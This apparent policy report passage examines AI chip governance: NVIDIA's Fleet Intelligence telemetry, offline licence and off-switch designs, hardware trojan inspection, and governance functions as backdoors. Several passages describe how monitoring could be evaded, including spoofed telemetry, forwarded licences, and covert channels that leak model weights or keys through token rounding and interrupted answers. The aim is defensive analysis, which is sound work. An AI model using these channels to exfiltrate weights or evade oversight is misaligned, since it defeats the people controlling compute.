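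The study objects that confidential computing and governance attestation have to defend against different adversaries. A company that sells private AI wants protection from a dishonest employee or cloud provider, and gains little from defending against a government that holds the chips and can influence their maker. Gloria Z thinks that years of testing could fix many software flaws, and is encouraged by open chip designs such as OpenTitan, parts of which are already in Chromebooks. But the study finds no settled solution for accounting for all the computing in a data centre, or for the vendor's control of the keys that make a report valid.

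The commercial argument is convincing to a regulator who supervises ordinary cloud companies, since most such companies would lose more from being caught than they would gain from cheating. It is much less convincing to a treaty partner, because a published monitor's answer is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Even the domestic regulator would have to keep checking that the scheme was properly maintained. Gloria Z would expect an attacker to start by exploiting lapses caused by complacency, such as neglected updates, ignored revocations and signature checks that no longer verify anything.

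## Choosing between live reporting and offline licences

A signed answer still has to get from the data centre to the verifier that requested it. Under live reporting, software on the operator's machines sends measurements to the verifier over the internet, and the verifier can notice when they change or stop. An offline licence is a signed file that the chip needs to keep running. The verifier sends it to the data centre and may get very little information back. NVIDIA has built a live reporting service, Fleet Intelligence, and now requires some customers to use it. Offline licences for AI chips are still at the design stage.

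### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views them on a dashboard. NVIDIA made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records each GPU's serial number and the server's name, public and private network addresses, software versions and last start time. It also takes regular readings of power, temperature, memory use, traffic between chips, and how busy different parts of each chip are.

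The list includes no code or training data, but it does include the share of time that the chip's tensor cores, its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, are active. From this reading, NVIDIA could estimate the 40% utilisation that the developer of the 90-day run on 16,384 chips wanted to keep private, and from that the total number of operations. NVIDIA gives an engineering reason for each item, and the reasons mostly make sense for an operator looking for faults. But an official checking whether a chip is still in Malaysia needs almost none of this data.

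The evidence of location is weaker. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", but the customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A smuggler could therefore assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called "Kuala Lumpur". TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, the timing method described earlier. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will check locations during audits.

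To provide evidence of a GPU's identity, the agent can ask it for a signed attestation report, once a day or on demand, and send the report to NVIDIA's attestation service. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For an H100, the service has only a serial number read by software, which a dishonest operator could falsify. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, the check also works only outside confidential-computing mode. Providers whose tenants insist on that mode therefore can't use it, even though NVIDIA developed attestation for those tenants.

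### Who receives the data, and what NVIDIA says it can't do

NVIDIA intends the identity and location records to be used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. This offers limited reassurance because the collected data includes the public network address, which often indicates the country.

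NVIDIA also has its own uses for the data. It plans to collect anonymous fault information from all its customers to predict failures, which may well benefit them but is unrelated to smuggling.

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it said the agent could only read data, not change a chip's settings. It also said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, backdoors or kill switches (functions that let someone else disable a chip remotely). As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out, NVIDIA could therefore find out that a chip was in China but could not switch it off.

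The agent's source code is public, so a dishonest operator could alter it and send invented readings. The signature on an attestation report would not expose this, because it covers the chip's identity and firmware but not its power use or utilisation.

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025 the software was optional. The partner rule for Southeast Asia, reported in November 2026, gave cloud companies a strong reason to enrol, because partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The wider requirement for neoclouds followed on 30 November. Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, as cited in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

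The change took less than a year and required no new chips. A customer who accepted the agent in 2025 because it was optional might reasonably ask what else could become compulsory.

Only about 100,000 GPUs use the software so far, roughly as many as NVIDIA plans for the Solstice supercomputer and less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The new rule also covers only neoclouds, so a shell company that bought chips from a reseller and never rented them out could fall outside it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures, and TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA hasn't given a start date.

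NVIDIA's main leverage is its control over who gets the next chips. Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new rules would slow business with honest customers, but said his company would promise to install the software if that helped it get approval. Many other companies will probably do the same.

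### How an offline licence works

An offline licence gives its issuer direct power over a chip, which NVIDIA says it does not have itself. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the 2024 RAND report on governance mechanisms proposed combining the licence with a meter that counts the chip's work and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal licensing scheme for existing chips. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular timing pulses that pace a chip's work.

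1. The owner sends the IDs of its chips to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator signs a licence for each chip it approves.
2. When a chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the ID is its own, that the signature is the regulator's, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number in permanent memory, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
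4. It counts down as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it refuses to do any more work.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that would last a little over six days.

RAND's version is less severe. According to Ansari, a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. An honest owner whose licence had expired could still run a few simple tasks, while a smuggler with 2,400 unlicensed chips would have only the computing power of 24 chips at normal performance. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts access to some of a processor's features.

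An attacker could try to load older firmware that doesn't check for licences. Petrie proposes that the chip permanently refuse older versions and that the regulator ask for signed proof that it does. The permanent memory for licence numbers is also limited. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses one, 60 bits would last five years with monthly licences but only two months with daily ones.

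Petrie thought in 2024 that engineers could develop a robust version in about six months. Two years later, Ansari still rates remote disabling as "requires R&D" and considers it politically speculative, because many states would not accept a foreign authority with that power. NVIDIA also opposes it, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

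### Thousands of locks on one chip

A licence check located in one part of the firmware is a single point of attack. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the issuer. The issuer signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance, and then lowers it by one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero again, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

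An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The blocks don't need to store any secrets, since checking a signature requires only the issuer's public key. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use around 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

Renewing offline licences for 2,400 chips, with 10,000 blocks each, would require 24 million signatures. With 16-byte random numbers and 64-byte signatures, the data would total only about 1.9 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

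Starting a chip with no allowance each time it powers on is especially useful against smuggling. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China would need a new licence as soon as it arrived, unless the smuggler kept it powered throughout the journey. But an honest data centre would also have to contact the issuer after a power cut before it could resume work.

Petrie's firmware design handles power cuts better. The chip loses the rest of its current allowance, but it can start again with an unused licence from its memory. Smugglers could exploit this by shipping chips with unused licences stored on them. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

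### How long a licence should last

At the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, a 30-day licence (2,592,000 seconds) covers at most

989 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

If someone diverts the chip just after a renewal, it stops within 30 days of running time unless someone renews its licence. But a licence file works wherever its chip is, so the smuggler's shell company could keep requesting licences from Malaysia and forwarding them to China. The issuer needs other evidence, such as a failed inspection, to know which chips to refuse. If inspectors take two months to discover the diversion, the chip could run for up to three months.

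For the table below, suppose that each new licence replaces whatever is left of the old one, so a chip never has more than one full term remaining, and that the operator renews halfway through each term. Petrie's designs instead add the new allowance to the old one, which could let an operator build up a reserve.

| Licence term | Most one H100 can do after its last renewal | Most 2,400 H100s can do | Renewals a year | Longest outage that never stops a chip |
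|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations | 2.1 × 10²³ | 730 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 104 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 45 days |
| 1 year | 3.1 × 10²² | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 6 months |

With 30-day licences, the chips in the diverted order would all stop before their combined computation reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but with 90-day licences they could pass it. These totals assume 16-bit numbers and full utilisation. Using 8-bit numbers would double them, putting the 30-day total slightly above the threshold, but at a realistic utilisation of 40% it would still be well below.

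A longer licence term means fewer records and less risk from an outage, but gives a smuggler more time to use a diverted chip. The operator can avoid part of this trade-off by renewing early. If it tops up a 30-day allowance every week, a chip always has at least 23 days left when an outage begins, and a diverted chip still stops within 30 days. This requires 52 renewals a year instead of 24. At that rate, 60 bits of permanent memory on existing chips would last less than 14 months.

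Petrie expects licences for security blocks to last for days, so there is time to restore communication after a failure. One variant avoids cryptography and authenticates a licence by revealing some of the secret bits stored in the block. Each licence uses up part of the secret, so Petrie suggests monthly rather than daily licences for that variant.

The dates of licence renewals can reveal more than the number of renewals. Suppose each licence allows 10²¹ operations and the owner asks for a new one only when the old one runs out. A chip at 40% utilisation would need a new licence after 29 days and a chip at 20% after 59, so the issuer could calculate utilisation from the dates alone. To prevent this, the issuer can give every chip a new licence on a fixed date each month, whether or not it has used its previous allowance. Each licence would cover the 2.6 × 10²¹ operations that a chip could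 perform in a month at full utilisation.

### Comparing the issuer with the live service

| | Fleet Intelligence | 30-day offline licence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Power, utilisation and traffic over time | Renewal dates and the size of the allowance |
| Identity | Serial numbers, server names and network addresses | Chip IDs, unless renewal is anonymous |
| Location | An estimate from delays, plus network addresses | Nothing, unless renewal requires a location check |
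| Isolated network | Doesn't work | Works, with files carried in by hand |
| Service fails | A gap in the record | Chips stop when their allowances run out |
| Power to refuse | NVIDIA can withhold partner status | The issuer can stop existing chips |

The offline licence is clearly better for privacy, but this depends on the regulator asking for little information. Petrie mentions that the regulator could also ask applicants for the owner's name, the chip's location and the purpose of the work. A monthly form with those questions would reveal less about the chip's activity than Fleet Intelligence does, but it could reveal more about the customer's plans.

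An outage does much less harm under live reporting than under offline licensing. If NVIDIA's servers went down for a month, every enrolled chip would keep working, although a smuggler might use the gap to move some. A month-long outage at a licence issuer would stop all chips on 30-day licences by the time it ended. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a site with 2,400 of them would lose about $173,000 for each day they stood idle.

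In Petrie's main design, losing every copy of the issuer's private key would be worse than an outage, because the chips would stop permanently. The matching public key is part of each block's circuitry, so nobody can replace it. Keeping backups in several places reduces that risk but gives thieves more targets, and anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

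Another safeguard is to require several parties to sign each licence. If two out of three agencies must sign, a thief has to steal two keys, and the loss of one key doesn't stop any chips. The same rule prevents any single agency from cutting off a customer. This would be particularly important in a treaty, where no country would want a rival to be able to turn off its data centres.

For most export controls, a monthly location check without the telemetry would be a better starting point than either option in the table. An official could then renew a chip's licence only if the check showed that the chip was outside China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which chips deactivate if they are moved to an unauthorised area, but presents such features as a supplement to export controls rather than perfect security.

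Tying licence renewal to the timing test makes mistakes much more serious. If a strict test failed to confirm more than half of the honest chips, as IAPS thought it might, more than 1,200 chips in the Malaysian order could stop working because of a poor internet connection, instead of just being recorded as "no proof yet". The issuer would have to accept an inspection or other evidence before refusing a renewal.

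### Renewing without revealing which chips are in use

Under Petrie's firmware design, the issuer already has the IDs of the approved chips, so their owners wouldn't have to apply every month. On the first of each month, the issuer could sign a licence for every approved chip and publish them all in one file. At 500 bytes each, licences for a million chips would take 500 megabytes. Operators could download the whole file, so the issuer would not learn which licences anyone used. Staff could carry the file into an isolated site without sending any data out.

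The file would need coded IDs that only the owners recognise, or competitors could use it to count one another's chips. The issuer would also have to give up Petrie's evidence that chips have used their old licences. A chip switched off for a year could then have twelve months of unused licences available.

Anonymous renewal lets the issuer count the chips that renew without identifying them. The random numbers from security blocks don't identify a chip, so the issuer could sign them without knowing which chips produced them. Without further checks, however, an owner could include numbers from smuggled chips. The one-time tags described earlier would prevent unlimited renewals. With each set of random numbers, the chip's root of trust would prove that the chip belongs to the order of 2,400 and provide its tag for the month. The issuer would reject any repeated tag and learn only how many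 chips had renewed.

If someone extracted a chip's key, they could use its tag to obtain a licence for a different chip. The total number of licences would still never exceed 2,400 a month, so each smuggled chip that ran would leave one chip in the order without a licence.

Anonymity also means that the issuer can't refuse licences to one customer in a group of fifty without refusing the other forty-nine. This protects customers from political pressure, but it also protects a customer who has diverted its chips. For export controls, it makes sense to put each order in a separate group, so that an official who finds 400 chips missing can stop licensing the chips in that order without affecting anyone else's.

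## Checking that the chip hides no other capability

A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that installs chips with a licence or location check has only the vendor's assurance that the same circuits can't also copy a model's weights or stop the chip on a secret command. A government that buys chips from a rival has even more reason to doubt this assurance.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) separates three things such a buyer has to take on trust: that the design is secure, that the factory built that design, and that nobody leaked the chip's secret keys during manufacture. Inspecting the chip cannot reveal whether someone has a copy of a key elsewhere. But the buyer can at least partly check the design and the manufacture, starting with the published documents and working down to the silicon.

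### The specification and the source code

A useful specification lists every message the mechanism can send or accept, with its length, contents and timing. For a location check, the list could consist of a 32-byte random number going in and a fixed-length signature coming out. If the chip sends more than that, the buyer can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the chip works.

Reviewers who have the source code can look for functions that the specification leaves out, such as a command that reads the chip's memory. They may still miss one, because a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary programming mistake. Their findings also don't apply to a chip that runs different code from the published version.

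A message of the right length can also contain hidden information. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature. If the firmware chose these numbers by a secret rule, it could leak a few bits with each signature to anyone who knew the rule, and the signatures would still be valid. The specification should therefore require a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

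### Reproducible builds and public logs

A reproducible build lets anyone check that the chip runs the code that reviewers read. The vendor publishes the source and the exact version of every tool and library used to build it. Anyone who compiles the source with these versions gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the chip's attestation report.

Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm, because building the same source twice often produces slightly different files. Developers commonly rely instead on a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement of which source produced which file. But Microsoft owns GitHub, so the statement would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer of American chips.

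The vendor could still sign a special firmware version for one customer. To rule this out, it can enter the hash of every version in a public log that allows only additions. The log combines its entries, pair by pair, into a single hash. Anyone who keeps a copy of that hash can detect later changes to old entries, and customers who compare copies can tell whether the vendor has shown them different logs. In a log with a million entries, 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that it contains a particular version. The chip's owner can then refuse any firmware that isn't in the log.

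The log makes a bad version visible, but somebody still has to look for it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install a firmware update about every three months or block the chip. Reviewers would then have to check about 20 versions in five years, each before its deadline.

### Open roots of trust

The chip itself computes the firmware hash, so a root of trust with a hidden function could report the approved hash while the chip ran something else. Several projects therefore publish the circuit design of a root of trust as well as its firmware. OpenTitan is a design for a complete small security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block that designers can build into a larger processor.

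Reviewers of an open design can find an undocumented command or a path by which software could read the secret key, but they learn nothing from that design about the rest of the chip. An accelerator could contain a flawless Caliptra block alongside an undocumented processor with its own access to memory.

Open designs also tend to include closed parts. *Baochip-1x* describes a 22-nanometre chip made for people who want to inspect their own hardware. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the chip's start-up code and "most of" the design source for its computing logic are open. Buyers have to trust the closed parts without inspecting them.

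Open designs for the governance functions themselves are at an earlier stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page gives late 2026 as the expected date for the lab's first "hardware governance design profile", with proof-of-concept systems to come later.

### Comparing the silicon with the design

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, so a firmware update cannot remove it. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and in manufacturing. Most chip designers, including NVIDIA, send their designs to another company's factory, where someone could alter the files or the masks (the stencils used to print the circuit).

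Designers assemble chip logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do something simple, such as inverting a signal. To check a finished chip, inspectors grind away its back, photograph the lowest layers with an electron microscope and use software to compare every cell with the chip's design.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) tested this on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of the 40 differences. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* adds that the detection software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole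 row of cells.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images and found that cleaner images, which the team had hoped would solve the problem, solved only part of it. They combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove the noise, and compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections in the chip. Their method found all 40 of the original changes, though with many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

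They also found cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. At 65 nanometres the closest pair was almost identical. In most of these pairs, one cell passes on a signal and the other inverts it. An attacker who swaps one for the other can reverse a decision inside the chip without moving any wires.

The researchers altered the design of Ibex, an open processor core, to show what this could do. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the circuit that checks permissions approve every request, which would have let any program read the processor's secrets. They did not manufacture the altered designs. They acknowledge that this trojan would be exposed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A trojan that stayed inactive until it received a secret trigger would require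 many more swapped cells.

The defence adds little area or power use if designers plan for it. Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine problem cell types from their 28-nanometre design, which increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Banning cells doesn't help with chips already in use. The researchers also expect look-alikes to become more common as features shrink, and leading AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

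Some alterations don't change the shape of any part of the chip. In 2013 Becker and colleagues described trojans that change only the doping, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that most forms of inspection would miss these trojans. Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron-microscope methods show doping, but expect that inspecting a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

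Huang's own method leaves the chip working. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nanometres, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip, even after the chip has been installed. Huang used ordinary digital cameras with the infrared filter removed, while an earlier laboratory system cost about a million dollars. His pictures show details as small as one to two microns, but a logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 microns tall. They would therefore reveal an extra block of memory, where a trojan might store stolen data, but not two swapped gates.

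Huang suggests closing this gap with a self-test, in which the chip computes a checksum from its own internal state. A trojan would need extra circuits to fake the right answer, and the more state the test includes, the larger those circuits have to be, until they are visible in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, but he has not tested this.

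| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | Memory blocks and other large structures | Individual gates | Yes |
| Electron microscope | Individual cells | Look-alike cells and changes in doping | No |
| Electron microscope set up to show doping | Some differences between look-alike cells | Anything outside the areas scanned | No |
| X-rays from a particle accelerator | The pattern of transistors | Changes in doping | Yes, but it has to travel to one of a few facilities |

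All of these methods compare the chip with its plan. Puschner and colleagues state that they assume the plan is free of backdoors. If the vendor designed the hidden function, the chip will match the plan, and the comparison won't reveal it.

### How many chips to take apart

If someone inserted a trojan by changing the mask, every chip made with that mask has it, so inspectors can find it by taking apart one chip, provided they can recognise the change. A buyer needs to have a larger sample inspected if someone may have altered or replaced only some of the chips, perhaps those meant for a particular customer.

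Suppose 1% of a very large delivery is altered. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% of the chips are altered, the buyer needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the altered share.

An electron-microscope inspection destroys every chip in the sample. If 24 of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian order were altered, destroying 300 would give the buyer about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only two were altered, the buyer would have to destroy about 1,860 chips to have a 95% chance. At $50,000 a chip, that would cost $93 million and leave about 540 chips to use. Dorschel and colleagues note that the inspection also needs expensive equipment and many hours of an operator's time.

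The buyer should choose the sample after delivery, because otherwise the supplier could set aside clean chips for the inspectors. No sample, however large, can reveal a swap if the replacement chip is indistinguishable from the original.

Destroying the chip also makes disputes over the findings hard to settle. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion, addresses how others could check an inspector's claim to have found a trojan. The inspector could stop halfway and keep the remaining layers as evidence, but would then have to prove that the half-destroyed chip was the one delivered. The discussion produced no protocol. Experts from rival states could take the chip apart together and hash each image as they make it.

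### Watching the running chip

A buyer can also run the chip on an isolated network and record everything it sends. This would catch messages that nobody requested, messages of the wrong length and attempts to contact unlisted addresses. It wouldn't catch a function that waits for a trigger. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

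A hidden function could also disguise its messages as normal traffic. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for fingerprinting a cluster's traffic includes a filter against this. The filter fills the unused parts of each message with zeros and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that nobody can use their timing as a code. Some fields have to be random for security. For these, each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.

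The filter can't rewrite the useful output, such as a chatbot's answers. A verifier can check those answers by repeating the computation, but it has to tolerate small rounding differences, which let a cheater hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

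A stolen 256-bit key would fit into 2,560 tokens, roughly the length of a long answer. Newer software reportedly makes repeated computations match exactly, which could remove most of this channel. Even then, an attacker could interrupt an answer at a chosen word and make the interruption look like a hardware failure. Each interruption can convey up to 13 bits, so 20 could convey the whole key.

### What warhead inspectors learned

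Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could do this, because plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The inspector has to be sure that the instrument's result is correct, while the host country has to be sure that the instrument reveals nothing beyond that result.

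An information barrier encloses the detector and its computer and lets out only the result, typically as a green or red light. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, have developed such devices together. This helps because neither side has to accept a device that the other built alone.

Choosing devices at random helps protect both sides from a device that someone altered after it was built. Suppose the two sides build ten identical devices and leave them in the host's care. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and three others to take apart. The host keeps the device used for the measurement, since it may still contain secret data. To cheat undetected, the host needs the inspector to measure with an altered device and find nothing wrong with the other three. Its best choice is to alter two of the ten, which gives it a 13% chance of success. Altering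 more makes the inspector more likely to measure with an altered device, but also more likely to find one among the three taken apart.

Some designers also deliberately use old processors. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. It came out decades before anyone thought of using it in a warhead inspection, so its makers are unlikely to have hidden a function for cheating in one.

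### A small device that both sides can check

Rival states could take the same approach to AI chips by inspecting a small device next to the accelerator, such as a guarantee processor or a network gateway, instead of the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate governance processor needs much less performance than the AI chip. Its designers could therefore use an older manufacturing process, such as 90 nanometres, at which Puschner and colleagues found every change. They could also leave out the look-alike cells. If each device cost $500, taking apart 300 would cost $150,000, compared with $15 million for 300 accelerators. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

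Checking an accelerator is harder in almost every respect, including the number of false alarms. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. If half of them are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has 4 billion cells. At the Bochum team's rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, the software would raise about 1.3 million false alarms per chip. For a small processor with 200,000 cells, it would raise fewer than 70, few enough for a person to look at each one.

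The inspectors would also need the accelerator's complete layout, which is among NVIDIA's most valuable secrets. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect such secrets. They conclude that no single technique provides enough protection, and would reserve the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. A small governance device would be a good candidate for those checks.

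But the device can only control what passes through it. If every cable out of the cluster runs through an inspected gateway, a recorder hidden inside an accelerator has few ways to get its data out. The gateway offers much less protection against a hidden command that shuts the accelerator down, because the trigger could arrive in an ordinary user's question. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of secret messages sent into the data centre to future work. A guarantee processor that counts operations using the accelerator's own counters also relies on hardware that nobody has inspected.

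The simplest processors are too slow for some of these jobs. A single fast network link carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 billion bytes, a second. The Apple II's processor ran at about a million cycles a second, so it could not have read one byte in 10,000. But it could probably handle a site-wide power meter that takes four readings a second. Two governments that can't agree on a complex processor might therefore do better to start with a power meter, even though it can only show whether a site is likely to be running a large training job.

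## How a governance function can become a backdoor

A chip's buyer may object to a function the vendor has announced, even if inspectors find no hidden circuit in the chip. A location or licence check gives somebody other than the owner a little power over the chip. Critics call that a backdoor and supporters disagree, partly because people use the word for four different things.

Secret access is a way into the chip that the owner doesn't know about, such as an undocumented command that copies the memory. Disclosed privileged access is publicly known, but someone other than the owner controls it, as when a phone maker keeps a spare key for the police. A remote off switch can stop the chip without exposing any data. An ordinary flaw is a programming mistake that lets an attacker in.

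In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access." A published location check can't meet that definition, but neither can the Clipper chip, which the US government announced openly and the Action Fund itself calls a backdoor. The definition leaves out disclosed access and ordinary flaws, which are most of what the critics worry about.

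### What each function could let in

A read-only location reply creates the least risk. The chip receives a 32-byte random number and returns a signature, and no valid request can make it do anything else. The verifier can learn only that the chip is on and roughly where it is.

A programming mistake in the code that handles the reply could still let an attacker in. Suppose the firmware reserves 32 bytes for the random number but doesn't check how long the message is, a mistake programmers have known about for decades and still make. If an attacker sends 500 bytes, the extra 468 overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may contain the address of the next instruction. If it does, the attacker can make the processor run other code, and the processor that signs replies has access to secret keys.

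A less obvious mistake is to sign location replies with the same key that signs attestation reports. To sign a long report, a chip normally hashes it and signs the hash, which is often 32 bytes long. If the location check signed any 32 bytes it received, an attacker could send the hash of a forged report and get back a valid signature for the forgery. Using a separate key would prevent this, as would having the chip add a fixed label, such as "location reply", to the bytes it receives and hash the two together before signing.

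A usage meter has to read more than some other governance functions do. If it reads only a counter, the worst it can do in secret is send out detailed readings instead of a total. If it sits on the data path, it could copy the traffic, and a fault in the meter could stop the chip.

A licence check is an off switch by design, even if everyone knows about it. An attacker who stole the issuer's key could keep chips running but not stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to block licence deliveries or delete chips from the issuer's approved list. A bug could also stop chips. If a faulty update made the firmware count cycles a thousand times too fast, a 30-day licence would run out in 43 minutes.

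An updatable rule engine, such as the proposed guarantee processor, could take on any of these roles. A developer might accept one that only counts operations and later receive an update that blocks certain work or reports on it. Anyone who holds the key that signs updates, including someone who stole it, could make that change.

| Function | Secret access | Disclosed privileged access | Remote off switch | Ordinary flaw |
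|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply | Extra information hidden in the reply | Learning that the chip is on, and its region | None | A bad request takes over the signing processor |
| Usage meter | A hidden record of activity | Asking for totals | None, unless traffic has to pass through the meter | Detailed readings leak |
| Licence check | A hidden command that cancels a licence | Deciding which chips may run | Yes, by design | A counting error stops honest chips |
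| Updatable rule engine | A special update for one customer | Changing the rules after the sale | Yes, if a rule can block work | One mistake affects every chip with the update |

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device from the National Security Agency (NSA) for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, an arrangement called key escrow.

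For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The sending chip encrypted that key with its permanent key, added its own identifier and a 16-bit checksum, and sent the package with the call. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the checksum was right. Police with legal authority could read the identifier in the package, obtain both halves of the permanent key, and use it to recover the temporary key.

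In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the checksum was too short. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random packages and test them until one passed, which took under an hour on average. The other phone would accept the fake package and decrypt the call, but the police would get a useless key.

Blaze's method stopped the police from listening in but didn't help outsiders do so. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, is therefore misleading when it says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Security experts separately warned that thieves might steal the escrowed keys. For AI chips, Blaze's result is better evidence that people can evade a governance function than that the function exposes their data.

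The Center adds that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. By 1996 the government had given up on it.

### The altered number in Juniper's firewalls

The other precedent started with a random-number generator. Many firewalls also encrypt the connections between a company's offices, and they need unpredictable numbers to make the keys. Firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had helped make a US standard.

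In simplified form, the generator has a secret number s and two public constants, P and Q. Each time, it calculates

output = Q^s mod p

next s = P^s mod p

If someone knows a number d for which P = Q^d mod p, they can raise the output to the power d and get the next s. From then on they can predict every number the generator produces.

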